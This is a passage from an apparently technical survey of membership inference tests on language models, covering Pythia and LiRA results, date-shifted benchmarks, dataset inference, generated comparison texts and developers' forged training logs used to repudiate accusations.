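*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, an early large-scale check, applied five scores to Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The scores were loss alone, loss minus a reference model's loss, zlib, Min-K% and the neighbour score. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a randomly chosen test portion. The researchers took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, so both groups had the same sources and dates.

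For the largest model, the AUC over the whole Pile was 0.513 with loss alone and 0.558 with the reference model. GitHub code was the only source for which any score exceeded 0.6, and even that result may have little to do with whether the model was trained on the code. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of membership tests, trained a classifier on word counts alone, without access to any model. It reached an AUC of 0.679 on the GitHub part of the same benchmark, compared with 0.690 for the best of the five scores.

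The study that tested Pythia gives two explanations for its results. One is that the model passes over a huge dataset only about once. In another family of models, trained with different numbers of passes, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes. Versions of Pythia saved during training showed the effect of data size. The AUC started near 0.5, climbed within a few thousand steps and then fell as the model trained on more text, even though the members tested always came from the latest 100 steps.

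The other explanation is that non-members overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in a Wikipedia non-member also occurred in the training data, as did 41.0% of those in a biomedical non-member paper. A model that has trained on a third of an article's phrases will predict the article fairly well whether or not the article itself was a member.

If the five scores were too crude, better ones would solve the problem, but if the model retains almost nothing specific to a text, no score will. The Pythia results cannot show which explanation is right, because none of the five scores used reference models retrained with and without each text.

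### What the strongest known test achieves

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran that missing experiment in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and applied LiRA, the likelihood ratio test that estimates separate distributions for every text. For each model size, they fixed a pool of web pages and trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About 64 models were trained on any given page and the rest were not, and LiRA used the page's loss in these two groups.

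No outside auditor could do this with a commercial model. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests could achieve in the same setting.

They trained each model for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing power according to the influential Chinchilla scaling rule.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
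| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped. On the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.594 with four reference models to 0.678 with 64, but going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%.

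The researchers had expected roughly equal results across sizes, since data and parameters grew together. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain part of the irregular pattern, or that another scaling rule would give steadier results. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA's power rose steadily with model size. Larger models retain more of a given dataset, but developers also train them on more data.

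When the amount of training data for the 140-million-parameter model was varied, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about one million texts and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger datasets. The low AUC for small datasets probably has the same cause as the near-chance results for the earliest versions of Pythia. With 50,000 texts in batches of 128, a single pass takes fewer than 400 steps, too few for the model to learn much. The decline for large datasets matters more for audits, because many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

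Banaei and colleagues' higher AUC on OLMo 2 is consistent with these figures because their reference model was nearly identical to the tested model. LiRA's reference models differ from the target in about half of their training data and in batch order, which adds noise to every comparison.

That noise makes verdicts on single texts unstable. For nearly 17 million texts, Hayes and colleagues used LiRA to estimate the probability of membership in each model that had trained on the text. The average probability was 0.543, barely better than a coin flip. For the same text, the estimate varied between models with an average standard deviation of 0.143. As a result, many verdicts changed from "member" to "non-member" when only the random seed and the rest of the training data changed.

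Even the highest scores were unreliable. Half the texts in the pool were members of the 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of the 1,000 that LiRA marked most strongly as members, 287 were non-members. The other 713 were also of little use as direct evidence, because the model would rarely reproduce them. For the text that was easiest to extract, a tester who gave the model the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

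The cruder scores used on Pythia therefore missed some signal, but most of the weakness remains even with the best available test.

### Evaluation sets that anyone could sort by date

These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier results. Shi, Ajith and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.74 for LLaMA-30B and 0.88 for GPT-3 when they introduced Min-K%. They did not know either model's training data, so they inferred membership from dates. In their evaluation set WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. In a second set, BookMIA, the members are well-known books that GPT-3 had memorised and the non-members are books first published in 2023 or later.

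Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how little such results prove. They extracted every date in a WikiMIA text and called the text a member if the latest date was before 2023. This rule identified 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published test had identified 43.2%. The rule never queries a model, so its success cannot have anything to do with training. A classifier that used all the words instead of only the dates reached 94.7%. They found similar rules for seven other evaluation sets:

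| Evaluation set | Measure | Best published test | Rule without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Power at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after a cut-off | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, before and after a cut-off | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Power at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Power at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
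| Project Gutenberg books | Power at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Power at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because most of the rules were trained on labelled members and non-members, whereas a score such as Min-K% needs no such training. A test that loses to a rule may also still detect whether a model was trained on a text. But researchers can only show that it does by using a set whose members and non-members can't be distinguished from the text alone, and none of these sets meets that condition.

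*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* gives a more direct demonstration by changing only the non-members. With the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and the reference-based score, the AUC on Wikipedia is 0.579 when members and non-members come from the same period, and 0.796 when the non-members were written after August 2023. The model and its training data are the same in both cases, so the increase comes from the difference in the articles' age.

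Narrowing the gap in dates does not fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting label for a conference with a deadline that month. Matching the original publication dates of books did not work either. Meeus and colleagues examined Project Gutenberg books first published between 1850 and 1910, some of which had gone online before a model's release and others after. A word-count classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.997, mainly because the site had changed its standard introductory text. When they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because the books that went online later contained fewer racial slurs.

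Meeus and colleagues report that at least ten new tests relied on such sets. They tried five of these tests on random splits of the Pile. Neither these five nor the older scores did significantly better than guessing on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

The practice continued after these warnings. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) evaluated their test on WikiMIA, BookMIA and WikiMIA-24, which has the same design as WikiMIA but a later cut-off. They acknowledge the date shift and explain that hardly any other test sets exist for OpenAI's closed models, whose training data are unknown. They also built a harder set from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which keeps the topics the same, but the members are still the older versions. Their set for fine-tuning data has a similar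 weakness because it compares instruction datasets that a developer used with others that the developer rejected. Some benchmark makers have stopped relying on dates. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, checks its non-members against a public training corpus.

An auditor can easily run the same check on their own data. If a classifier trained on word counts can separate the suspect set from the comparison set, a gap in loss between them is not evidence of training. A classifier that fails to separate them gives only limited reassurance that the sets are comparable, because a language model may pick up differences that word counts miss.

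### LiRA's precision under realistic conditions

Even with a fair evaluation set, published power figures can lead an auditor to trust an accusation too much. That trust should depend on the *precision*, the share of accusations that are correct, which depends on both the test and how many of the tested texts are members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured precision for classifiers of images and purchase records. They trained 256 models per configuration and used each in turn as the target, with the others as reference models.

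The first change was to train the models better. In the setup of the original LiRA experiments, the average loss on new images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 71 times the loss on the training images. LiRA relies on this difference. Standard methods against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images during training, reduced the ratio to 1.88 without reducing accuracy. Starting from a model pretrained on other images reduced it to 1.36. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's power fell from 10.3% to 2.7% and then to 0.5%.

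The second change was to the threshold, which earlier evaluations had set using the target model's own labelled members and non-members. An outside auditor does not have these labels. Setting the threshold this way also guaranteed a measured precision of 100% for every model at a false positive rate of 0.001%. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, so that rate allowed only 0.25 false positives, and the threshold had to lie above every non-member's score.

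An auditor has to take the threshold from the reference models instead. This gave the following averages on CIFAR-10, with a stated false positive rate of 0.001%:

| Training method | Power | Actual false positive rate | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Against overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
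| Against overfitting, from a pretrained model | 0.08% | 0.017% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

In the second row, the actual false positive rate was 33 times the stated one. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between target models. The last precision figure has a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, so accusations were nearly all correct for some models and nearly all wrong for others, and an auditor with only one target cannot know which case applies.

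These are small classifiers, so the percentages do not carry over to language models, but the mechanism probably does. A language model that has processed its data once also has almost the same loss on members as on similar non-members. When the two loss distributions nearly coincide, the test loses power, and thresholds from reference models become unreliable because small differences between training runs determine which examples fall in the tail.

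The flagged images also varied between runs. Over 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 CIFAR-10 images at least once at the strictest threshold, but only 367 of them in every run. Jebreel and Sánchez got better agreement by ranking the images by how much their scores differed between models trained with and without them. The rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.835. Taking the top 2.24% of each ranking gave 368 images common to all runs, about as many as LiRA, out of only 2,280 selected at least once. About 70% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in another run remained in the top 3%.

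They therefore recommend using LiRA to rank records by risk, but advise against relying on one run to identify a small set of records at an extreme threshold. This ranking shows which records would be easiest to detect if a developer trained on them. It can help a developer decide which records need protection, or an auditor decide which texts to test, but it is not evidence that a particular model was trained on any of them.

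### Close neighbours of true members

A false positive rate is an average over many non-members, and the rate for non-members that closely resemble a member can be much higher. Rezaei and Liu (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They took the images that a test marked most confidently as members and searched another public dataset for images of the same class with a similar internal representation in the model. The model had not trained on any of these neighbours.

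For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the test that subtracts the average loss of models not trained on an image had a false positive rate of 0.003% on ordinary non-members and roughly 5% on the neighbours, an increase of 1,842 times. LiRA's rate rose from 0.034% to about 1.1%. The increase varied a lot, and on a set of house-number photographs LiRA's rate only tripled.

Rezaei and Liu describe how a defendant could challenge such a test in court. An auditor presents a list of images that the defendant supposedly trained on, along with proof of a low false positive rate. The defendant doesn't need to know how the test works. It finds new images similar to those on the list, such as images published after training ended, and asks the court to run the test on them. If the test flags many of these as well, the stated error rate no longer supports the accusation. Rezaei and Liu compare this with DNA evidence,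 where experts calculate the probability of a chance match for the relevant population group because genetic variants differ in frequency between groups.

For text, the closest parallel is the earlier experiment with near-duplicate news articles. But tests do not always mistake text that resembles training data for training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* describes a test on slightly altered copies of Pythia's training texts. When the researchers replaced tokens at random, loss alone flagged none of the copies, even when they had replaced only one token, at thresholds that flagged up to 10% of ordinary non-members. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with ones of similar meaning, the reference-based score flagged 4.0% of arXiv copies and 8.2% of Wikipedia copies, compared with 10% of ordinary non-members.

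The two results probably differ for two reasons. A random token is out of place and raises the loss sharply, while a near-duplicate news article reads naturally. Pythia had also retained very little about its members, so there was little for a copy to inherit, whereas the models in the news experiment had been fine-tuned on the articles.

A rights holder can therefore misread either result. If the test flags an article, the model may have trained on a syndicated copy or an earlier draft, so the rights holder can claim only that it trained on this article or something very close to it. The developer may also have used a copy that differs from the tested one by a few words, even if the test does not flag the article.

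### Where loss-based tests do work

Repeating the training data makes the largest difference. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so the total amount of training was the same. The AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. With a 140-million-parameter model and about 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen.

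Repeating training data can raise AUC without raising power at a strict threshold. In the experiment with two passes over half the data, LiRA identified fewer members at very low false positive rates after the second pass than after the first. This also happened at some later passes when the larger model trained ten times on seven million texts, even though AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

Repetition also helps explain why the sign votes over short windows did so much better on fine-tuned models than any score did on Pythia. The other reason is that the model before fine-tuning, if the developer has published it, is a nearly ideal reference.

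Some texts are also easier to detect than others after a single pass. The training texts that LiRA identified most reliably tended to be longer and to contain more words that are rare in other texts, or characters missing from the model's vocabulary. Texts seen late in training were easier to detect than those seen early. An auditor with a large archive can therefore test long documents with unusual vocabulary first, provided they fix the selection rule before computing any scores and apply the same rule to the comparison set.

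## Choosing what to compare the suspect data with

However auditors pick the texts to test, they also need a substitute for the models trained without those texts, which an outsider cannot train. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual substitute measures the wrong thing. The false positive rate that matters keeps the text *x* fixed and takes the probability over all the models that the developer might have trained without it. Published tests instead estimate

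$$\Pr_{x'}\,[\,T(f,x') \in S\,]$$

where the model is fixed and the probability is over other texts *x′* that the auditor believes to be non-members.

The false positive rate estimated from comparison texts can differ greatly from the rate across training runs without *x*. Suppose that across those runs, the loss on *x* is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, while the loss on every other non-member is always 1. An auditor who declares membership whenever the loss is below 0.5 will wrongly accuse half of all innocent developers. But every comparison text has a loss of 1, so the auditor estimates a false positive rate of 0, and adding more comparison texts would not change the estimate.

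The problem disappears if the owner drew *x* at random from a set of candidates before publishing it, because *x* is then no more likely than any other candidate to stand out unless the model was trained on it. Most substitutes for the missing models are attempts to imitate this random draw after *x* has been published. They work only if the suspect and comparison texts are exchangeable.

When a developer has published its recipe, researchers can build some of the missing models. Banaei and colleagues compared the tested model with a twin that differed only in the inserted documents, and also with references that an outsider might obtain. A model trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing, measured by AUC. To reach 80% power, a test of the whole collection needed 13 matched pairs with the twin, 14 with the reordered model, and 87 with the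 public checkpoint from just before the training stage. A single reference model shows how predictable a text is, but not how much the loss on it varies between training runs. The researchers also still needed each document's held-out partner to account for what the model had learned from related texts.

### Later texts, matched texts and unpublished drafts

Texts written after a developer finished collecting data are a popular choice because they can't have been in the training data. But the comparison is valid only if the older and newer texts differ in nothing but whether the model trained on them, and that assumption failed badly in the date-split evaluation sets. Maini and colleagues tested Min-K% on two sets of Wikipedia texts that Pythia had not trained on: articles from after 2023 and texts from the Pile's validation portion. Min-K% still identified the older texts as training data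 with an AUC of 0.7.

A more careful auditor looks for non-members that resemble the suspect texts. Meeus and colleagues, for example, compared arXiv papers from the month before OpenLLaMA's cut-off date with papers from the month after. Das and colleagues found that even adjacent months can differ, and Zhang and colleagues raise problems that would remain even if the two sets matched perfectly.

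A model's official cut-off date may be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets can contain some data from after the official date, so some of the texts treated as non-members may be members. This makes the two sets more alike and real training harder to detect. A worse problem is that a cut-off date gives only the date of the newest data. If a developer with an April 2023 cut-off had last scraped a newspaper's site in 2022, every article from March 2023 would be a non-member. The test would correctly find no evidence of training on those articles, and the newspaper might conclude that the developer had not used its older articles either. Texts from just before the cut-off are also less likely to be memorised, because they have had little time to be copied across the web.

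Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts. A newspaper could compare the model's loss on a published article with its loss on earlier drafts that were kept private. This works only if the published version is a random choice among the drafts, which it rarely is. Editors publish the most polished draft, which may well be easier for a model to predict.

Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was as likely a title as the real one. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still predict the Harry Potter version better than the Leo Osborne version, because it has trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. Choosing the name at random doesn't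 make the comparison fair, because the training data depend on which name was chosen even when the books are excluded. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

The same confusion has come up in court, where authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. A model could also do this after training on reviews and Wikipedia pages. The effect should be small for a text that nobody quotes or discusses, so drafts are probably a safer comparison for an obscure technical report than for a bestseller. However, few owners could prove that their text had no such influence.

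### Dataset inference with a held-out set

The best-known test that relies on a comparison set is LLM Dataset Inference, from Maini and colleagues. It pools many weak scores in five steps:

1. Divide the suspect set and the comparison set at random into halves, A and B.
2. Compute the 52 scores for every text, put them on a common scale and limit the influence of outliers.
3. On the A halves, fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for comparison texts.
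4. Apply the fitted weights to the B halves, which gives one number per text. After deleting outliers, run a one-sided t-test of whether the suspect texts have a lower average.
5. Repeat with ten random divisions and combine the p-values.

The division into halves is essential because a regression on 52 scores will always find some combination that separates the texts it was fitted to, even if the sets differ only by chance. If the texts are independent and come from the same distribution, that combination will separate the B halves no better than chance, so the t-test on them remains valid.

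The rule for combining the p-values is

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

The rule for combining p-values is strict, and ten p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.18. Twice the average of any set of valid p-values is also a valid p-value, even if the tests depend on one another. A combined value of 0.1 or less should therefore occur at most about 2% of the time under the null hypothesis, provided each t-test is sound.

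Maini and colleagues applied the method to Pythia and the 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts per set, it detected training on all 20 parts at a threshold of 0.1. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of them. To check for false positives, they split each part's validation texts into two sets of 500 and compared those. None of the 20 comparisons gave a false positive. That is encouraging, but 20 trials without an error are still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

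The two sets in these trials were random splits of the same source. With 1,000 texts on each side, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations is enough for a single t-test to give a p-value of 0.1. That difference corresponds to an AUC of 0.516, about what loss achieved on the largest Pythia model when training really did cause the difference. A distribution shift of the same size produces the same p-value. The regression is fitted only to separate the two sets, so it will use such a shift if the features reflect it.

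Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested the method under conditions that look nearly ideal. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 and ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts. The model had trained on neither group, but the method reported training every time:

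| Passages taken from each post | AUC of a text classifier | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.552 | below 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.532 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.582 | below 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.586 | below 0.001 |

Zhao and colleagues blame small differences in topic between posts. Since they had shuffled the posts, though, the two groups could differ only by chance, and a valid test should allow for chance. The likelier fault is that the t-test treats passages from one post as independent. If *m* passages come from each post and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the t-test assumes by a factor of

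$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 25 passages per post and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.8. The false positive rate is then about 25% for a nominal 5% test and about 10% for a nominal 0.1% test. The rate rises further if passages from the same post end up in both the A and B halves, because the regression can then fit the topics of particular posts that also appear in the t-test. An auditor can avoid both errors by keeping each document in one half and averaging its passages into a single score.

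The experiment also suggests a way to cheat. An author could deliberately supply a comparison set that differs slightly from the suspect set, and the method would count the difference as evidence of training. An honest author who shows the held-out texts to anyone risks a developer training on them later.

### Dataset inference with generated text

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the comparison set instead. They assume that the generated text matches the original, or that the auditor can measure and subtract any remaining difference.

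It is hard to produce comparison texts that match the suspect texts. GPT-4's paraphrases of the suspect texts used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" much more often than the originals, and a small classifier distinguished paraphrases from originals almost perfectly. The best of the four approaches tested cuts the author's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on most of them. It then splits each remaining passage into a beginning and an ending, and the fine-tuned model writes a new ending for the same beginning. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated ones the comparison set.

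| Way of generating the comparison text | AUC, word counts | AUC, small GPT-2 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrases the text | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 completes a shortened text | 0.792 | 0.992 |
| Model tuned to prefer natural text | 0.502 | 0.589 |
| Fine-tuned model completes short passages | 0.500 | 0.522 |

Even at an AUC of 0.522, ordinary dataset inference gave p-values below 0.001 for members and non-members alike. The method therefore adds a correction that uses two classifiers. Both estimate the probability that an ending is generated, but one sees only the text, while the other also sees membership scores from the tested model. For each pair of a generated ending *g* and a real ending *r*, the auditor computes

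$$D = [c_{\text{both}}(g) - c_{\text{both}}(r)] - [c_{\text{text}}(g) - c_{\text{text}}(r)]$$

and runs a one-sided t-test of whether the average of *D* is above zero. If the tested model trained on the real endings, its scores should help to tell them from the generated ones. If it did not, the scores should add nothing to what the text already reveals.

Generated text tends to be simpler than human writing, so it often has a lower loss. An unrestricted regression can give loss a negative weight, which makes this difference in style look like evidence of training. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues also require all the weights to be positive.

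On the blog posts, the membership scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 for members (p = 0.01) and from 0.538 to 0.539 for non-members (p = 0.13). On 16 parts of the Pile, the p-value was below 0.05 for every member set and above 0.05 for every non-member set. But four of the 16 non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the original method's threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly identified them as training data.

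One weakness of the correction is that it assumes the text classifier finds every difference in style that the membership scores could reveal. The classifier has two layers and trains on 2,000 short passages, whereas the scores come from a much larger language model, and a large model's loss is a fairly good detector of machine-written text. If the classifier misses a difference, the scores can improve the separation even if the model never trained on the suspect set.

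### How the methods did on real benchmarks

Zarzecki and colleagues tested both versions of dataset inference and a third method, CoDeC, which measures how the model's predictions change when the prompt includes other examples from the same dataset. The 335 trials covered 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding up the results by method gives the following numbers of correct verdicts:

| Data and models | Held-out set | Generated set | CoDeC |
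|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts of the Pile (Pythia) | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Three benchmarks (OLMo 2) | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical exam questions (seven medical models) | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish instruction and alignment data (eleven Polish models) | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| **Total** | **105 of 144** | **25 of 47** | **71 of 144** |

The total of 201 correct verdicts, or 60%, makes some of the methods look better than they are. In the Pile trials, half the sets were members, so a method that always gave the same answer would get 16 of 32 right. CoDeC did this, reporting training on every set. The method that used generated text detected none of the 16 member sets and wrongly reported training in four of the 16 other trials.

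Dataset inference with a held-out set produced no false positives in the Pile trials, and its four errors were all failures to detect training on Common Crawl web pages. Each set had 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, so the method can work on small samples when the comparison set is a random split.

Benchmarks do not usually come with random splits. OLMo 2's developers had trained the model on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but according to Zarzecki and colleagues not on those of MMLU, which tests general knowledge, or DROP, which tests reading. With the official test questions as the comparison set, the method correctly identified GSM8K as training data for all three model sizes. It also identified MMLU and DROP as training data for all three, giving six false positives in six trials. The researchers suggest that the official training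 and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction. Their explanation is likely but not certain, because a forgotten copy of the training questions in the pretraining data would produce the same pattern.

An auditor can check whether the suspect and comparison texts differ for reasons unrelated to training by running the same test on a model whose public training data do not contain the benchmark. If the test flags that model too, its results on other models can't be trusted. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a difference between the texts could affect some models more than others.

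On specialised data, the method's errors were mostly failures to detect data that the models had trained on. It detected 4 of the 14 cases in which a medical model had trained on a set of exam questions and missed the popular MedQA set every time. With the Polish models, it often missed instruction data, for which the available sets had only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples. It also wrongly flagged all five base models as trained on alignment data, which developers use only at a later stage.

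Zarzecki and colleagues attributed the failure of generated text to the small size of the benchmarks. A generator fine-tuned on 2,000 documents writes poor imitations, and the text classifier separated them from real endings with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Adding the membership scores then raised the AUC only from 0.880 to about 0.90 on web pages that Pythia had trained on, and made almost no difference on European Parliament proceedings.

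The results for Hacker News, a technology forum, show the correction's weakness. For posts that Pythia had not trained on, the scores raised the AUC from 0.899 to about 0.93. For posts it had trained on, the AUC rose only to about 0.91. The test therefore wrongly indicated that all four models had trained on the unseen posts, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.049, and did not detect their training on the others.

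When the researchers switched to Zhao and colleagues' own generated sets, which came from generators trained on nearly all of each source, the text classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. The number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 of 32, and the test made no false accusations. But it still detected only 7 of the 16 member sets and missed both Common Crawl and Stack Exchange at every model size. Zhao and colleagues had detected training on both with a different Pythia model, so the method also seems sensitive to details of the setup.

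Zarzecki and colleagues applied both CoDeC and dataset inference with a held-out set to Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose training data are not fully public. Most families looked contaminated on some benchmark, but dataset inference did not flag any Gemma 3 model on GSM8K. From this and Gemma's low CoDeC scores, they infer that Google probably did not train these models on the GSM8K training questions. The absence of a flag is weak evidence for this, because dataset inference often missed training in the medical models. However, the absence of a flag does make a large difference between the GSM8K splits less likely, which lends some support to the positive results for the other families.

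### Using neighbours instead of other models

A different approach keeps the idea of a separate baseline for each text but gets it from the tested model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, from September 2026, describes a version of LiRA that needs no reference models. LiRA's cheaper variant estimates how models trained without *x* would score *x*. The new method replaces those values with the tested model's own scores on *n* similar examples, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

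$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(f,x_j), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s(f,x_j)-\hat\mu\right)^2$$

It then measures how far the score of *x* lies above this distribution, using the normal curve as before. This assumes that scores change smoothly, so that a non-member close to *x* gets roughly the score *x* would have got if the model had not been trained on *x*.

It is hard to choose how far the neighbours should be from *x*. Distant neighbours provide little information about *x*, while the model's memory of *x* extends to very close ones and hides the effect of training. The best distance depends on how strongly the model memorised *x*, which is what the auditor wants to find out. The researchers found no rule for setting it. They took neighbours from a test set or used an image generator to produce variations of *x*. The strongest results came from scoring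 the variations on an early checkpoint, before the model had memorised much.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, this version identified 85.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 97.0% for LiRA and 23.4% for an earlier method that needs no reference models. When the classifier was trained with added noise to protect privacy, the figures were 2.5%, 12.2% and 0.7%, respectively. All these numbers come from favourable conditions. The researchers gave the inserted images wrong labels to make the model memorise them, reported the best of several generator settings and used early checkpoints, which outsiders usually lack. They tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. The older neighbour score for text did little better than guessing on Pythia.

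Two of the researchers, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, also helped write the argument against using membership tests as proof, and that argument applies to the new method too. In the example with the two-valued loss, all the neighbours would have a loss of 1, so a loss of 0 on *x* would look like overwhelming evidence, although half of all models not trained on *x* would produce it. The method suits a developer that wants to measure how much its own model leaks, because the developer knows which examples it inserted and can check the error rate directly.

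### When the developer answers with a training log

An accused developer can also offer its own comparison by showing that training without the disputed example could have produced the same model. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, call this a proof of repudiation.

A training log lists the model's parameters after each step and the batch of examples that led to the next step. A verifier repeats some of the steps and accepts the log if the recomputed parameters are close enough to the recorded ones. To remove an example *x* from the log, the developer replaces each batch that contained it. For each replacement, the developer draws, say, 200 random batches without *x* and keeps the one that would have changed the parameters most similarly. An update averages over the whole batch, so a good replacement is often available.

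Kong and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers. Five membership tests gave the same results on the original model and the one from the forged log for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. With LiRA and another test designed for low false positive rates, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%. The developer could thus present a model that apparently never saw *x* and show that the auditor's test still flags *x*. Kong and colleagues argue that this creates reasonable doubt however low the test's false positive rate is.

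The reply does not contradict the statistical result, because a p-value of 0.001 already allows for one innocent training run in a thousand to give such a result. The forged run is also not a typical run without *x*. The developer chose its batches to imitate updates computed with *x*, so *x* still influenced the run. The log shows only that an innocent explanation is possible, whereas a civil court deciding a copyright claim would normally ask which explanation is more probable.

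Repudiation also fails for unusual examples, because no combination of other examples produces a similar update. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model trained on one example at a time. Membership tests also tend to work best on unusual examples, so the accusations with the strongest evidence should be the hardest to repudiate.

The verifier may also be able to spot the forgery. Repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same parameters, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order and round differently. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared these ordinary errors with the errors from forging. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary ones at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times with bfloat16,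 a less precise number format.

Repudiating a single text requires replacing only one example per batch, which is much harder to detect. The errors ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the size of ordinary errors, depending on the example and the stage of training. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some were no larger than ordinary errors. The forger has to replace the text every time it occurs, so a verifier who checks all the steps has several chances to catch a bad replacement.

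The tolerance is hard to set because the size of the differences depends on the hardware. On one type of graphics processor, repeated steps for a small digit classifier differed by about 10⁻⁸, but a log recorded on another type could differ by up to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer for having used different hardware. Demanding an exact match requires the original hardware and software, with the processor's automatic speed optimisations turned off. Suliman and colleagues measured no error under those conditions.

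The largest model in either study had fewer than six million parameters. For a language model with seven billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a complete log would need 14 gigabytes per step, or 1.4 petabytes for 100,000 steps. A developer would more likely keep occasional checkpoints, and a verifier would then have to repeat all the training between two of them. Ordinary rounding errors can accumulate during that training and make a forgery harder to detect.

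## Permutation and rank tests

If the suspect and comparison texts are exchangeable, an auditor can shuffle them between the two sets to see how large a gap in scores chance alone produces. This works however skewed the scores are, so the auditor doesn't need a t-test or to assume the scores are normally distributed. The same idea works for orderings, such as the order of the questions in a benchmark or the order in which a developer fed documents to a model.

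### The permutation test

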